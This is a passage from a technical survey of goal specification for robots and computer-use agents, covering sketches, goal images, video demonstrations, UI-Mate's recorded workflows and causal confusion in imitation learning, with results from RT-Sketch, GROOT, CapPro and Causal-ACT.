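| Move near, with 5 to 9 distractors | not tested | 4.78; 0.13 | 7.95; 0.67 |
| Ambiguous or unfamiliar sentence | 8.03; 0.40 | 4.45; 0.13 | not tested |

The three policies performed broadly similarly on the ordinary skills, and most of the average ratings fell between "agree" and "strongly agree". Results within each test varied by about one to three pixels, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. The error measure is also not quite fair to RT-1, because it measures the distance to a position that only the visual policies were shown. "Move the can near the apple" doesn't specify which side of the apple or how close. Closing a drawer is the only skill whose sentence fully specifies the final position,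 and the only one on which RT-1 had the lowest error.

Adding five to nine distractor objects to the counter doubled the photograph policy's error on the "move near" task, from 3.89 to 7.95 pixels, while the sketch policy's error rose from 3.49 to 4.78. The photograph policy also retried excessively in two thirds of its attempts, up from a third. In one trial it was supposed to move a blue bag of crisps near a Coke can but picked up a blue Pepsi can instead.

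An operator put the distractors on the counter after matching the scene to its reference image, so the goal photographs presumably didn't show them. The sketches didn't either. The policies probably differed because only RT-Sketch had been trained on goals that omitted things in the scene. Its training drawings left out the arm and much of the background, whereas RT-Goal-Image's training photographs contained everything in view when the recording ended.

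The last row of the table is harder to interpret because it mixes two problems. Some of its 15 scenarios were ambiguous, such as "move apple near orange" with several oranges on the counter. Others used wording that RT-1 had not met in training. "Move left apple near orange" is clear to a person, but RT-1 had never learned such spatial terms. When told to move a bag of crisps to the left, it began opening a drawer. "Complete the rainbow" was even less like the wording it knew. The error of 8.03 pixels, against 4.45 for sketches, therefore reflects RT-1's limited vocabulary as well as the ambiguity of sentences. Newer policies have reduced the vocabulary problem. The π0.7 model of Ai and colleagues can follow requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", but a larger vocabulary cannot resolve which of two oranges a speaker meant.

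The sketches in the main comparison were also more exact than the word "sketch" suggests, because people traced them over a camera image. When people drew free-hand on a blank canvas beside the image, the error on "move near" rose from 3.49 to 7.21 pixels. Sundaresan and colleagues argue that tracing is practical because the robot's current view is always available as a guide, but the user must still work out where the moved objects should go and draw them there.

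### Too much detail, and too little

Sundaresan and colleagues attribute the retrying to excessive attention to pixel-level detail. The robot kept correcting a scene that was already good enough for someone who only wanted the can near the apple. Because its movements were less exact than the photograph, some corrections knocked objects off the table or undid earlier progress.

When the task was to stand a can upright, both visual policies made the opposite mistake. They put the can in the right spot but stopped without turning it, although the goal picture showed it standing. RT-1, which had only the sentence, stood cans up but not reliably in the right place, so the recordings evidently contained enough information to learn the movement. The visual policies may have failed because moving a can across the counter changes many more pixels than standing it up on the spot, which leaves a policy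 that compares whole images little to correct once the can is in place. Sundaresan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The pixel measure does not detect the failure, because the centre of a can is in nearly the same place whether the can is standing or lying down. On this skill it ranks the photograph policy first, with an error of 4.18, and RT-1 last. The human raters noticed the problem because they had the sentence in front of them. Anyone who scores a robot by comparing its final scene with a picture has to decide which features of the picture matter, just as the robot does.

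### What a single picture cannot express

Many ordinary instructions have no single picture that expresses them.

- **Choice.** A photograph of an orange beside an apple can't convey that any fruit would do. A rough outline comes closer, and in one of the distractor trials any of several fruits matched the drawing. The same vagueness has a cost, because RT-Sketch fairly often moved the wrong object to the right place.
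- **Prohibitions.** "Keep the cup away from the laptop" allows countless arrangements. A photograph of one of them looks like a request for that arrangement, and a photograph of the forbidden one needs an added mark, such as a cross, whose meaning the robot must already know.
- **Order.** The final scene is the same whether the person wanted the cup washed before the plate or after it.
- **Manner.** He and Myers give the example "pour the water slowly", which describes how to do a task more than what to achieve.
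- **Objects out of view.** If the cup belongs in a cupboard with the door shut, the final photograph shows a shut door. It would look the same with the cup in another cupboard.

A series of pictures can show the order of the steps. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2026), intermediate goal images guide each stage of a block-building task, and placement errors accumulate without them. In *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the software that draws the pictures tended to draw the completed step again and send the robot back to it, because the scene at the end of one step looks almost the same as the scene at the start of the next. The remedy was to train it to draw the next step's goal whenever the two scenes looked alike. The system also uses the original sentence throughout to keep track of the whole task.

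Sentences are least effective at specifying exact placement. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, the text instruction is to press one red block upright onto a base and align another with it, and the goal image specifies the distance between the blocks.

### Are pictures over-specified?

Goals differ in how exactly they fix each feature and in whether they indicate which features matter. The common summary that images are over-specified and language is under-specified conflates these two properties. A photograph of the red cup by the sink fixes the cup's position, colour and angle very precisely, but by the earlier count it leaves all 64 candidate tasks open. The sentence about the upright cup singles out one of those tasks, though its "left" could cover half the counter.

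A photograph is therefore rich in detail but under-specified as a task. It becomes over-specified only when a policy treats every detail as required, and a policy may also require too few, as in the case of the upright can. Sentences can also contain too much detail. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tested π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, on putting an apple in a pan. The model's performance fell when the instruction also specified an approach from overhead, the angle of the gripper and the moment of release.

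Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured how a machine weights the contents of a goal image. They studied robots that plan with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after a series of actions. The planner tries out many series in imagination and keeps the one whose predicted end looks most like the goal. It compares compressed codes of the two images, by the squared distance

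$$\lVert \hat{z}_{\text{end}} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 .$$

This formula does not mark the object as more important than the arm or the table. In nine simulated tasks, Sakib and colleagues moved the arm and the object separately. Shifting only the hand by 5 centimetres raised the distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object off target. A planner that minimizes this distance will therefore put the arm in the photographed pose even if that leaves the object in the wrong place. Such a planner solved none of 72 test episodes, even when a perfect simulator made its predictions.

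A simple linear readout could locate the object from the same image codes, so the failure came from how the information about the object was weighted. Replacing the final photograph with a frame 20 steps ahead in a recording of the task solved 65 of the 72 episodes, because a robot that matches the recorded arm poses one after another moves the object along the way. But this requires a recording of someone doing the task, which is far more than a single picture.

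If the arm's pose doesn't matter, the goal can leave it out. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) replaced a full three-dimensional scan of the finished scene with a few numbers for the target position. In the task where a simulated arm moves a cube, these numbers didn't specify the arm's pose, and planning succeeded about as often as with the full scan. But this method requires the person to know in advance which object matters and give its coordinates.

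### Later tests of goal images

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the finding that goal photographs mislead robots in busy scenes, though none repeats the three-way comparison. The closest is *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* by Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026), who trained a real arm on 550 demonstrations of pushing blocks to a spot, pushing two together, or separating one from a cluster. One policy received a goal photograph, and the other received two points the user had clicked on the camera image, plus a label for the kind of push.

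In simple scenes, the photograph policy succeeded in 60, 60 and 30 per cent of trials on the three tasks, and the clicked-point policy in 85, 70 and 65 per cent. In clutter, the photograph policy succeeded in 30 to 40 per cent of trials and the clicked-point policy in 50 to 70 per cent. Bui and colleagues suggest that flaws in the photographs explain the lower success rates. To make one, a person had to do the task first and could easily nudge a neighbouring block by accident. The photograph then showed that block's new position as part of the goal.

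The results support this only in part. With five blocks on the table, success at pushing one to a spot fell by 30 percentage points for the photograph policy and by 35 for the policy given points. Clutter hurt the photograph policy and left the other unaffected only when the task was to push two blocks together. Each cluttered test had ten trials, so a gap of 30 percentage points is three trials. The policy given points also had a label for the kind of task, which the photograph policy had to work out from the picture.

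Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, marked the target object with a box on the camera image and updated the box at every step. Simulated arms reached the target in 99.9 per cent of trials, for familiar and new objects alike. Arms given either a photograph or a text description of the target learned poorly, so the result doesn't favour words over photographs. The photograph was also a close-up of the object, not a picture of a finished scene. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the box is ambiguous too, because it marks a cup without showing that the robot should take it by the handle.

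A sentence can also select what matters in a goal image. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the goal image and added a description of the task, which controls what the network extracts from both the goal and the current view. They tested their planner on three simulated tasks, adding up to eight moving look-alikes of the target. With all eight present, it kept 83.8 per cent of its success rate in scenes without look-alikes, against 42.0 per cent for planners that weren't given the sentence. Training those other planners on scenes with distractors did not reliably help.

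Part of the advantage may come instead from the training data. Shen and colleagues' network learned from pairs of images, one with distractors and one without, which showed it exactly what to ignore. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) achieves similar robustness in a maze without a sentence, by training its image codes to treat scenes as equal when they behave the same way under the robot's actions. This removes drifting dots, which don't matter to any task in the maze, but it could not determine which of two movable cups a person wants in a particular place.

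### Joining pictures to sentences

Each kind of goal supplies information that the other lacks, and several systems combine them. Myers and He had 7,000 recordings with sentences and 47,000 without. Their model, GRIF, converts sentences and images into the same kind of code, so one policy can learn from all the recordings and a user can still give it instructions in words. Most instructions describe a change, so GRIF matches each sentence to a pair of images, the start and the goal, and can disregard what stays the same between them.

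It learns the match by contrast. Leaving out a scaling constant, the standard loss for a sentence $\ell$ that belongs with start $s$ and goal $g$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(f(s,g)\cdot h(\ell)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(f(s_j,g_j)\cdot h(\ell)\big)},$$

where $f$ and $h$ are the networks that produce the codes, and the sum runs over the right pair and a number of wrong ones. The loss is small when the sentence's code resembles the right pair's more than the others'. The choice of wrong pairs turned out to be important. When they came from anywhere in the data, the networks often learned to recognize the room and ignored the task, since matching a sentence about a pot to a kitchen with a pot was enough. He and Myers therefore drew up to half of the wrong pairs from other tasks in the same scene.

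On 15 tasks with a real robot, GRIF generalized best, while a policy trained only on the recordings labeled with sentences completed none. GRIF still handles instructions about how to perform a task poorly, such as how fast to pour, because images of the start and end don't show this.

In many newer systems, the user gives only a sentence, an image generator draws the finished scene, and the robot follows both. In *GIFT*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added such pictures to vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models of images and text. One model's success rate on four simulated tasks rose from 51.3 to 67.7 per cent. Results depended heavily on the quality of the picture. On stacking blocks, the model succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the sentence alone, 52.5 per cent with the true final frame added, and none with pictures from a weaker generator.

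Without the sentence, the same model's success on grasping and stacking fell to zero. RT-Goal-Image worked without any sentence, so Fang and colleagues' conclusion that pictures can't replace language is too broad. Their model had learned from sentences all along, had only one pass through the data to adapt, and trained unstably without them.

A picture generated from a request contains no further information from the person. If someone asks for the cup "by the sink", the generator has to draw it on one side or the other, and its inductive bias determines which. The system in *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) first predicts the regions where the objects are and where they should end up, then draws the scene. A user who could see those regions could correct the placement before the robot moved.

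The image generator can still contribute knowledge that the robot lacks. Ai and colleagues' training data for π0.7 included recordings of food being moved from a fridge to a microwave, but none of the reverse. When they asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, generated pictures were critical to its success. The instruction was already unambiguous, and the pictures helped the robot follow it even though the training data showed only the opposite movement.

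## A video clip as the instruction

A video clip shows how a scene came about, which a goal photograph leaves out. GROOT, the Minecraft agent that Cai and colleagues built in 2023, takes a short gameplay recording as its only instruction, with no text. Someone who wants wood shows it a few seconds of a person chopping trees, and the agent should then chop trees wherever it is. Precise written descriptions of gameplay are expensive to collect, while recordings of people playing are plentiful.

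### From a clip to a goal vector

GROOT's encoder compresses the clip into a goal vector, a set of numbers that represents what the player in the clip was doing. Its policy then plays the game with that vector as an extra input.

The encoder turns each frame into numbers that describe its contents. A transformer then compares every frame with every other, including later ones, and stores the results in a few summary slots. For each number in the goal vector, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread. During training, it draws a random value from that range, which blurs fine detail. After training, it uses the mean. At each moment, the policy combines the game frames so far with the relevant parts of the goal vector and outputs key presses and mouse movements.

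To train both networks, Cai and colleagues cut recordings into segments of equal length. The encoder turns a whole segment into the goal vector. The policy then goes through the same segment frame by frame and predicts the player's next action. This is behavioural cloning, and as in hindsight relabelling, the label comes from the recording itself. If a video has no record of the key presses, another network, called an inverse dynamics model, infers them from the change between frames.

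This works because the goal helps with prediction. A player with an axe who faces a tree may chop it or walk past, and the frames so far don't settle which. A vector that helps to predict the next actions must therefore contain something about the player's choice. The networks learn by minimizing

$$\lambda_{1}\sum_t -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_{1:t}, g) \;+\; \lambda_{2}\sum_\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(g \mid s_{0:T}) \,\|\, p(g \mid s_{0:\tau})\big),$$

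where $s$ stands for frames, $a$ for actions and $g$ for the goal vector, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. The first term is the cloning error. In the second, $q$ is the encoder, which sees the whole segment, and $p$ is a second encoder that sees only the frames up to moment $\tau$. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their outputs differ, so it penalizes anything in the goal vector that the second encoder could not have guessed from the segment so far.

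### What else the vector can store

The encoder's input includes the end of the segment, so it could store the player's moves one by one, such as walking forward for two seconds, going left around the boulder, then chopping. The policy would then do very well in training but walk into a boulder that stood somewhere else. The second term penalizes this, because the second encoder can't predict such details.

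Terrain, viewpoint and the tool in the player's hand are usually visible from the first frame. They are also visible to the second encoder, so storing them incurs almost no penalty. Training also doesn't teach the policy to ignore them, because a snowy clip is always paired with a snowy game, just as RT-Goal-Image's training photographs always matched the outcome.

Cai and colleagues tested the second term by training a version without it. Full GROOT collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood as this version, in tasks that both require navigating unfamiliar terrain. The two versions did about equally well at shooting a bow, which doesn't depend on the terrain. Each result comes from ten episodes.

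Goal vectors for seven activities mostly formed separate clusters, but some overlapped. Cai and colleagues suggest that this happens when the behaviour is similar, as with chopping trees and harvesting crops, which both consist of repeated "attack" actions. In such cases the vector records the motion better than the object. GROOT also often failed to select the right item, such as a pumpkin head or a bucket of lava, so it built a snow golem in only 60 per cent of attempts and made obsidian in 50 per cent.

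### How well GROOT followed its clips

The main evaluation had 30 tasks, such as collecting wood, shearing sheep and building a snow golem. Every reference clip came from a different biome, Minecraft's term for a type of landscape. Each agent made ten recordings per task, and three experienced players did the same tasks. Ten players then compared pairs of recordings, using criteria written for each task. After 1,500 comparisons, GROOT's chess-style rating was 150 points above the next best agent's, which corresponds to winning 70 per cent of the time, but well below the human players' ratings.

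The change of landscape is good evidence that GROOT doesn't need matching terrain. Researchers could test the tool in a similar way by showing the agent a clip of someone chopping with an axe and then giving it a sword. Cai and colleagues also found GROOT quite sensitive to the choice of reference clip, so the ratings may depend a good deal on which clips they chose. They suggest that a goal space learned without human guidance may not match what people mean by a clip.

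### STEVE-1 and the missing diamonds

STEVE-1, which Lifshitz and colleagues built in 2023, takes its goal from 16 frames, less than a second of play. During training, these frames come from the player's near future, so the policy learns to produce a scene that looks like them. STEVE-1 can also take a sentence, which a separate network converts into the same kind of goal.

Cai and colleagues compared how well the two agents found diamonds, which lie mostly between levels 7 and 14 underground. To find them, an agent digs down to level 12 and then mines horizontally. They gave GROOT one 128-frame clip of each activity and switched from the first to the second at the right depth. GROOT stayed level for a long time and found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs. STEVE-1 dug down quickly, but after the switch it stayed level only briefly before sinking to the unbreakable bedrock. It found no diamonds in 25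 runs, even though they tried various visual prompts.

The diamond counts alone are weak evidence. If the agents were equally good, GROOT would still get all four successes about one time in 18. The depth records are more convincing because they show STEVE-1 failing at the part of the task that its goal describes poorly. A fraction of a second in a tunnel looks much the same whether the tunnel is level or slopes down. STEVE-1 did better than GROOT on crafting tasks, where the outcome nearly defines the task.

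A short window may also work better if it is renewed during play. *MineDreamer* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reused STEVE-1's trained policy but kept generating new goal pictures from a sentence and the current view. Its agent nearly doubled the performance of the best agent in the paper's comparison.

### What a clip adds, and what it leaves open

A clip can show order, manner and duration. A clip of someone building a snow golem shows that the two snow blocks come before the pumpkin on top. Another of the 30 tasks is to dig three blocks down and then fill the space above, so its last frame probably shows little besides dirt. Horizontal mining has no final scene because the task is to keep going.

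A video clip can leave it unclear when the agent should stop. GROOT's mining clip lasts about six seconds, but the person wants the agent to mine for much longer. That clip ends because the recording stopped, whereas a clip of building a snow golem ends because the golem is finished. The order of tasks can also be ambiguous. When Cai and colleagues joined a clip of chopping trees to one of hunting animals, GROOT collected wood in a forest and hunted on a plain, at about 60 per cent of its usual rate. The joined clip could mean "first wood, then meat" or "whichever is nearby", and the results fit both readings because the test counted wood in one place and animals in another.

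The largest new ambiguity is whether the robot should copy the person's motion or reach the same result. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, separate these possibilities with four cases that differ in the robot's surroundings, and they don't tell the robot which case it is in. Suppose a person steeps a tea bag in a cup. If the robot has the same objects in the same places, copying the motion works. If the tea bag has moved, the robot must reach the same result by a different movement. If it has loose leaves instead of a bag, the result will look different, and only the goal of making tea carries over. If it has only matcha powder, it has to stir instead of steep.

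The nine models tested did about equally well in the first three cases and much worse in the fourth. On tasks absent from training, every model succeeded less than 13 per cent of the time. Models that received the video did better than those that received a detailed caption, although the captions included the purpose, the layout and each arm's movements. The two groups of models also differed in design, so the video may not explain the whole difference. Matcha isn't always the right answer either, since someone who wanted ordinary tea might prefer the robot to stop and say that there was none.

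When a video shows a failed attempt, a robot that copied the motion faithfully would fail too. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) describes a method for humanoid robots that uses both the motion and the intended result. A vision-language model guesses the intended result from the video and writes a reward for it. The robot first learns to imitate the person up to the point of failure, then learns to finish the task. Other systems discard the motion. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes one that infers the goal, separates intended effects from incidental changes, and plans its own movements. Such a system would skip the useless steps that children copied from the puzzle box, but it would also miss any particular way the person wanted the task done.

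### One human video for a robot

In *One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe CapPro, a system built on π0.5 that lets a robot use a single video of human hands as guidance for a task it has never trained on. The robot also receives a sentence describing the task.

CapPro takes eight evenly spaced frames from the video, and a learned selector keeps 32 visual features from each. CapPro labels each frame with its position in the video, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This preserves order but discards speed, so a careful pour and a hasty one would have the same labels. Four further slots combine the video with the robot's current camera view to pick out the part of the demonstration that matters now.

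Text also shapes how CapPro learns to interpret videos. Chen and colleagues divided each training task into phases and captioned each one, for example "Move and rotate the fan". During training, the four slots had to contain enough information to predict the caption for the current phase. The robot does not receive captions when it is in use.

The system was trained on 13 simulated tasks, with five human videos and 550 robot recordings for each. It was then tested on 26 new tasks, with one video for each. The table shows the success rates as percentages.

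| Version | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only, no video | 64.4 | 10.5 |
| Video features added directly | 43.5 | 6.9 |
| Full CapPro | 68.9 | 29.5 |
| One caption per task instead of per phase | 76.5 | 12.7 |
| No caption training | 69.6 | 10.7 |
| Slots hidden from the part that chooses actions | 63.8 | 10.3 |

Adding the video directly made π0.5 worse, and removing any one of CapPro's main parts lowered performance almost to the level without video. The phase captions made a large difference even though the robot doesn't receive them when it runs. They probably teach the network to divide a video by what each stage accomplishes. With one caption per task, the system did better on its training tasks but much worse on new ones, which suggests that it learned to recognize whole tasks instead of following their steps.

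The same pattern appeared on a real robot, in ten trials per task. CapPro folded trousers, which it had not trained on, in seven trials, and the version without video never did. It sorted workpieces into the right containers in only two.

Every version in these comparisons received the sentence, so they measure what the video adds but not how well the robot would do with the video alone. Pairing the sentence for one task with the video of another would show which the robot follows. The version of π0.5 in *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the video's effect, because it receives only a generic prompt and has to infer the task from the video.

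### A recorded demonstration on a computer

Computer work suits demonstrations because a recorder can capture every click and keystroke exactly. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026), an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, turns such a recording into text before using it. A vision-language model looks at the screen before and after each action and writes down what the person did, why, and how to recognize the target. The software then groups the actions into subtasks, each with a goal and a checkable sign of completion. It leaves out screen coordinates, so the agent has to find each button on the live screen.

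The user's instruction stays in the prompt alongside this workflow. The agent sees a checklist of all the subtasks but detailed steps only for the current one, because showing all the steps at once could make it jump ahead. Its training included workflows that partly or completely failed to match the screen, so that it would learn to rely on the screen when the two differed.

On 33 office tasks, one demonstration raised the rate of complete success from 17.2 to 35.4 per cent, and the average share of each task completed from 67.9 to 81.1 per cent. One game-building task was to set which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, UI-Mate changed a single copy of the character in one level, but with one it changed the template behind all the copies, as the demonstrator had done. The two actions look nearly identical on screen and the instruction could have meant either, but the recording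 showed which was intended.

On another set of 30 tasks, demonstrations raised the average score from 40.3 to 65.8 per cent but lowered the score on four tasks. The Tencent team had also chosen these tasks because UI-Mate failed them without help, which left more room for improvement than a random selection would have. More importantly, every demonstration showed the same task the agent then had to do. The results show that a recording helps an agent repeat a task, but not that it can tell what to change when the task is different.

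The tests don't separate the value of the recording's pictures from that of its text. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated them using YouTube tutorials on 211 tasks. Its agent succeeded on 46.8 per cent of tasks without tutorials and 50.3 per cent with short segments that combined screenshots with written actions. Success fell to 45.6 per cent when the screenshots were removed, and to 45.8 per cent when the agent was shown the whole video instead of the relevant segment. A transcript of the narration gave 46.7 per cent, about the same as using no tutorial. Pictures may matter more for tutorials because the software must infer the clicks from the video. It can do so by the same inverse dynamics method that GROOT uses, which *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied to screen recordings to produce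 about 53,000 sequences of actions.

To find out whether an agent has understood a demonstration, the tester has to vary the rule it should learn. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 160 tasks three alternative rules, such as three ways of capitalizing the same notice. The agent received the rule as text, as a video or not at all. Without the rule, no agent succeeded more than 8 per cent of the time. On computer tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 82 per cent of the time with either text or video, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 76 per cent of the time with text and 77 per cent with video. Weaker models did better with text, and their success rate with video fell by more than half when the test data differed from the data in the recording. They had apparently learned what was on the screen more than the rule behind it.

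GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98 per cent of questions about the rules of robot tasks but completed only 20 per cent of the tasks. So a robot that fails a task after watching a video may still have understood the video.

### Filing the March report, then April's

Suppose an office worker records herself filing the March sales report on 2 April. In May she gives the agent this recording and the instruction "File the April report."

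| In the recording | For April | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens "Sales March", the top file in the folder | Open "Sales April" | A folder where April's file isn't at the top |
| Selects 1 to 31 March | Select 1 to 30 April | A February recording that ends on the 28th |
| Closes an update notice | Close it only if it appears | A recording without the notice |
| Sorts the rows by region | Unclear | Whether the finished report depends on row order |
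| Copies the total, 48,210 | Copy April's total | The April spreadsheet |
| Dates the form 2 April | Probably use the day of filing | A report filed on another day of the month |
| Sends it to Dana Ruiz for approval | Unclear | Earlier reports, or a list of approvers |
| Clicks "Submit" at the lower right | Click "Submit" wherever it is | A screen with a different layout |

Replacing "March" with "April" throughout would produce 31 April and leave the form with last month's filing date. UI-Mate's conversion resolves the last row by discarding coordinates, and the agent can use the live screen to deal with the update notice. For the row about Dana, the result depends on how the vision-language model words the step. "Send to Dana Ruiz" and "send to the approver" both describe the recording, but they may lead to different recipients in May. The model's guess is in plain text, unlike GROOT's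 goal vector, and the user can correct it in the UI-Mate app before the agent starts.

As with the clips at the sink, a second recording helps only if it differs from the first in the details that are still unclear. The system in *Teach and Grow* (2026) learns robot tasks from a few demonstrations. It keeps the roles and order that the demonstrations share, works out details such as positions afresh, and generalizes only as far as the demonstrations vary. If Dana also approved February's report, a recording of that month would leave her row unresolved. An example from a month when she was on holiday would settle it, and the worker's sent mail may already contain one.

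The number of steps can change too. If March had three regional offices and April has four, the agent must repeat part of the recording one extra time. The Tencent team ran into this problem in a pilot with ten demonstrations of related but different tasks. The demonstrations helped on balance once the team repeated the relevant segment the right number of times, but the results were still unstable.

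Before relying on the agent, the worker could test it on a copy of the system. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes two useful kinds of variation: changing the starting state, for example by closing the spreadsheet, and changing the values in the instruction, such as the month. The check must change with the values, because comparing a correct April report with March's file would mark it as wrong. These tests can't establish who should approve the report if the office hasn't recorded that. Since the agent can't take back figures it has sent to the wrong person, it should ask before clicking "Submit".

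## Causal confusion: imitators that respond to the wrong cue

A person watching the sales recording can tell that the update notice has nothing to do with filing a report. A cloned policy lacks the background knowledge to tell this and uses whatever helps predict the next action, which can include effects of the demonstrator's own actions.

Causal confusion is an imitator's reliance on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard blacked out. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but only the one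 without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

### Why the recordings hide the mistake

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light gets two frames wrong per stop. It misses the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and brakes for one frame after the driver has let go, when the light is still on. It matches the driver in 980 of the 1,000 frames. Testing it on recordings held back from training gives about the same score, because a human is driving in those too.

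On the road, the policy's own actions control the light. The car sets off with the light off, so the policy doesn't brake. The light therefore stays off, and the car never brakes. Ten of the 20 frames the policy got wrong were the moments when the driver decided to brake. These frames matter most, but the training error gives them no extra weight.

The light predicts braking because the light and the next moment of braking have a shared origin. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and also turns on the light. An intervention breaks this link. In the made-up recording, the driver is braking in 190 of the 200 frames with the light on, so

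$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95.$$

If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would ignore it and brake as often as usual:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{light on})) = 0.20.$$

The "do" means that somebody set the light instead of observing it. Cloning learns the first probability, but a policy that will control the light needs the second.

This is also why extra information can make an imitator worse. Without the dashboard, the network has to learn to find the pedestrian, because nothing else predicts braking as well. If the dashboard is included, the network can rely on that instead, which is easier and fits the recordings almost perfectly.

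Besides the thought experiment about the car, de Haan and colleagues cite results from policies that Wang and colleagues had trained to drive in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when it drove, it went only about half as far and had more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and more collisions (6.49 against 3.38, though the collision counts varied a great deal). Past positions show what the driver was just doing, much as the brake light does.

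### Masks and interventions

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues proposed a solution that starts by splitting each observation into $n$ separate factors, such as the light, the pedestrian and the car's speed. This gives $2^n$ possible sets of causes, as with the features at the sink. A mask $G$ represents one set as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each factor that the policy may use.

Training a separate policy for every mask would take far too long, so one network learns them all. Each training step draws a random mask, hides the factors marked zero, and asks the network to predict the expert's action $A$ from what remains of the observation $X$. The network minimizes

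$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell\big(f(X\odot G,\;G),\;A\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\odot$ multiplies each factor by its one or zero. The mask is also an input, which lets the network distinguish a hidden factor from one whose value happens to be zero. After training, changing the mask changes which factors the policy relies on.

The recordings can't be used to identify the right mask, so the search needs new information. One option is to run the policy for a whole episode with one mask and record the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each factor adds to the reward, and the software favours factors with high estimates when it draws the next mask. Thirty factors allow more than a billion masks, but the regression has to estimate only about 30 numbers because it assumes that each factor contributes separately.

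The other option is to ask the expert. The software lets a mixture of the policies act, picks out the situations where the choice of mask changes the action most, and asks what the expert would do there. A useful situation to ask the driver about would have a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off. If the driver says to brake, masks that keep the light and hide the pedestrian become much less plausible.

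The 2019 tests used five simulated tasks, which were driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), hopping on one leg (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Trained agents served as the expert. To create a misleading cue, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to each observation, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. Policies given the cue needed many more demonstrations to do well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the cue predicted held-out actions better than the policy without it but played worse.

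Trial runs identified the correct mask in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. GAIL, an imitation method that repeatedly acts and compares its behaviour with the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to perform as well on Hopper. The cue made no significant difference to GAIL, probably because its own actions produced the cue throughout training. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. With trial runs, the policies did as well in Pong and UpNDown as policies that used the same compression without the cue, and they improved in Enduro.

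Expert queries worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the game's score. The method also depended on separate factors. Mixing MountainCar's factors together lowered the average reward from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

Statistics on the recordings alone would not have exposed the cue in MountainCar. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the cue shared 0.654 bits, more than the weaker true cause. A standard test for causes measures how much information each factor adds once the previous moment is known. All three added almost nothing, and the cue added the most. Even a true cause adds little in this task because the previous state and action largely determine the next state.

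### Later tests

**Causal-ACT.** Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that the mask method can work without separating a camera image into independent factors, which is difficult. Their method, Causal-ACT, builds on ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a form of cloning that predicts a sequence of robot movements at once. It applies a mask to 153,600 image features and searches for a good mask through trial runs.

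In a simulated task, one robot arm picked up a red cube and passed it to the other. Six extra cubes lay in fixed places during training, and Chen and colleagues removed them for the test. With the six extra cubes present, ACT completed 89 per cent of transfers and Causal-ACT 96 per cent. The table shows the results without them, as percentages of 150 episodes.

| Training | Touched cube | Lifted cube | Passed it over |
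|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 87 | 54 | 23 |
| Causal-ACT | 88 | 84 | 82 |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 91 | 82 | 48 |
| ACT, mostly six extra cubes, varied places and colours | 75 | 59 | 34 |
| ACT, one to six extra cubes, varied places and colours | 100 | 98 | 91 |

Causal-ACT did far better than ACT with the same demonstrations. Some of the gain came from training under random masks, since even a randomly chosen mask raised success to 48 per cent. Causal confusion may also explain only part of the original failure. If ACT had only been using the fixed cubes as landmarks, moving them around in training should have largely fixed the problem, but success rose only to 34 per cent (fourth row). A nearly empty table was probably unfamiliar in itself. Varying the number of cubes worked best, but someone has to guess in advance what will vary.

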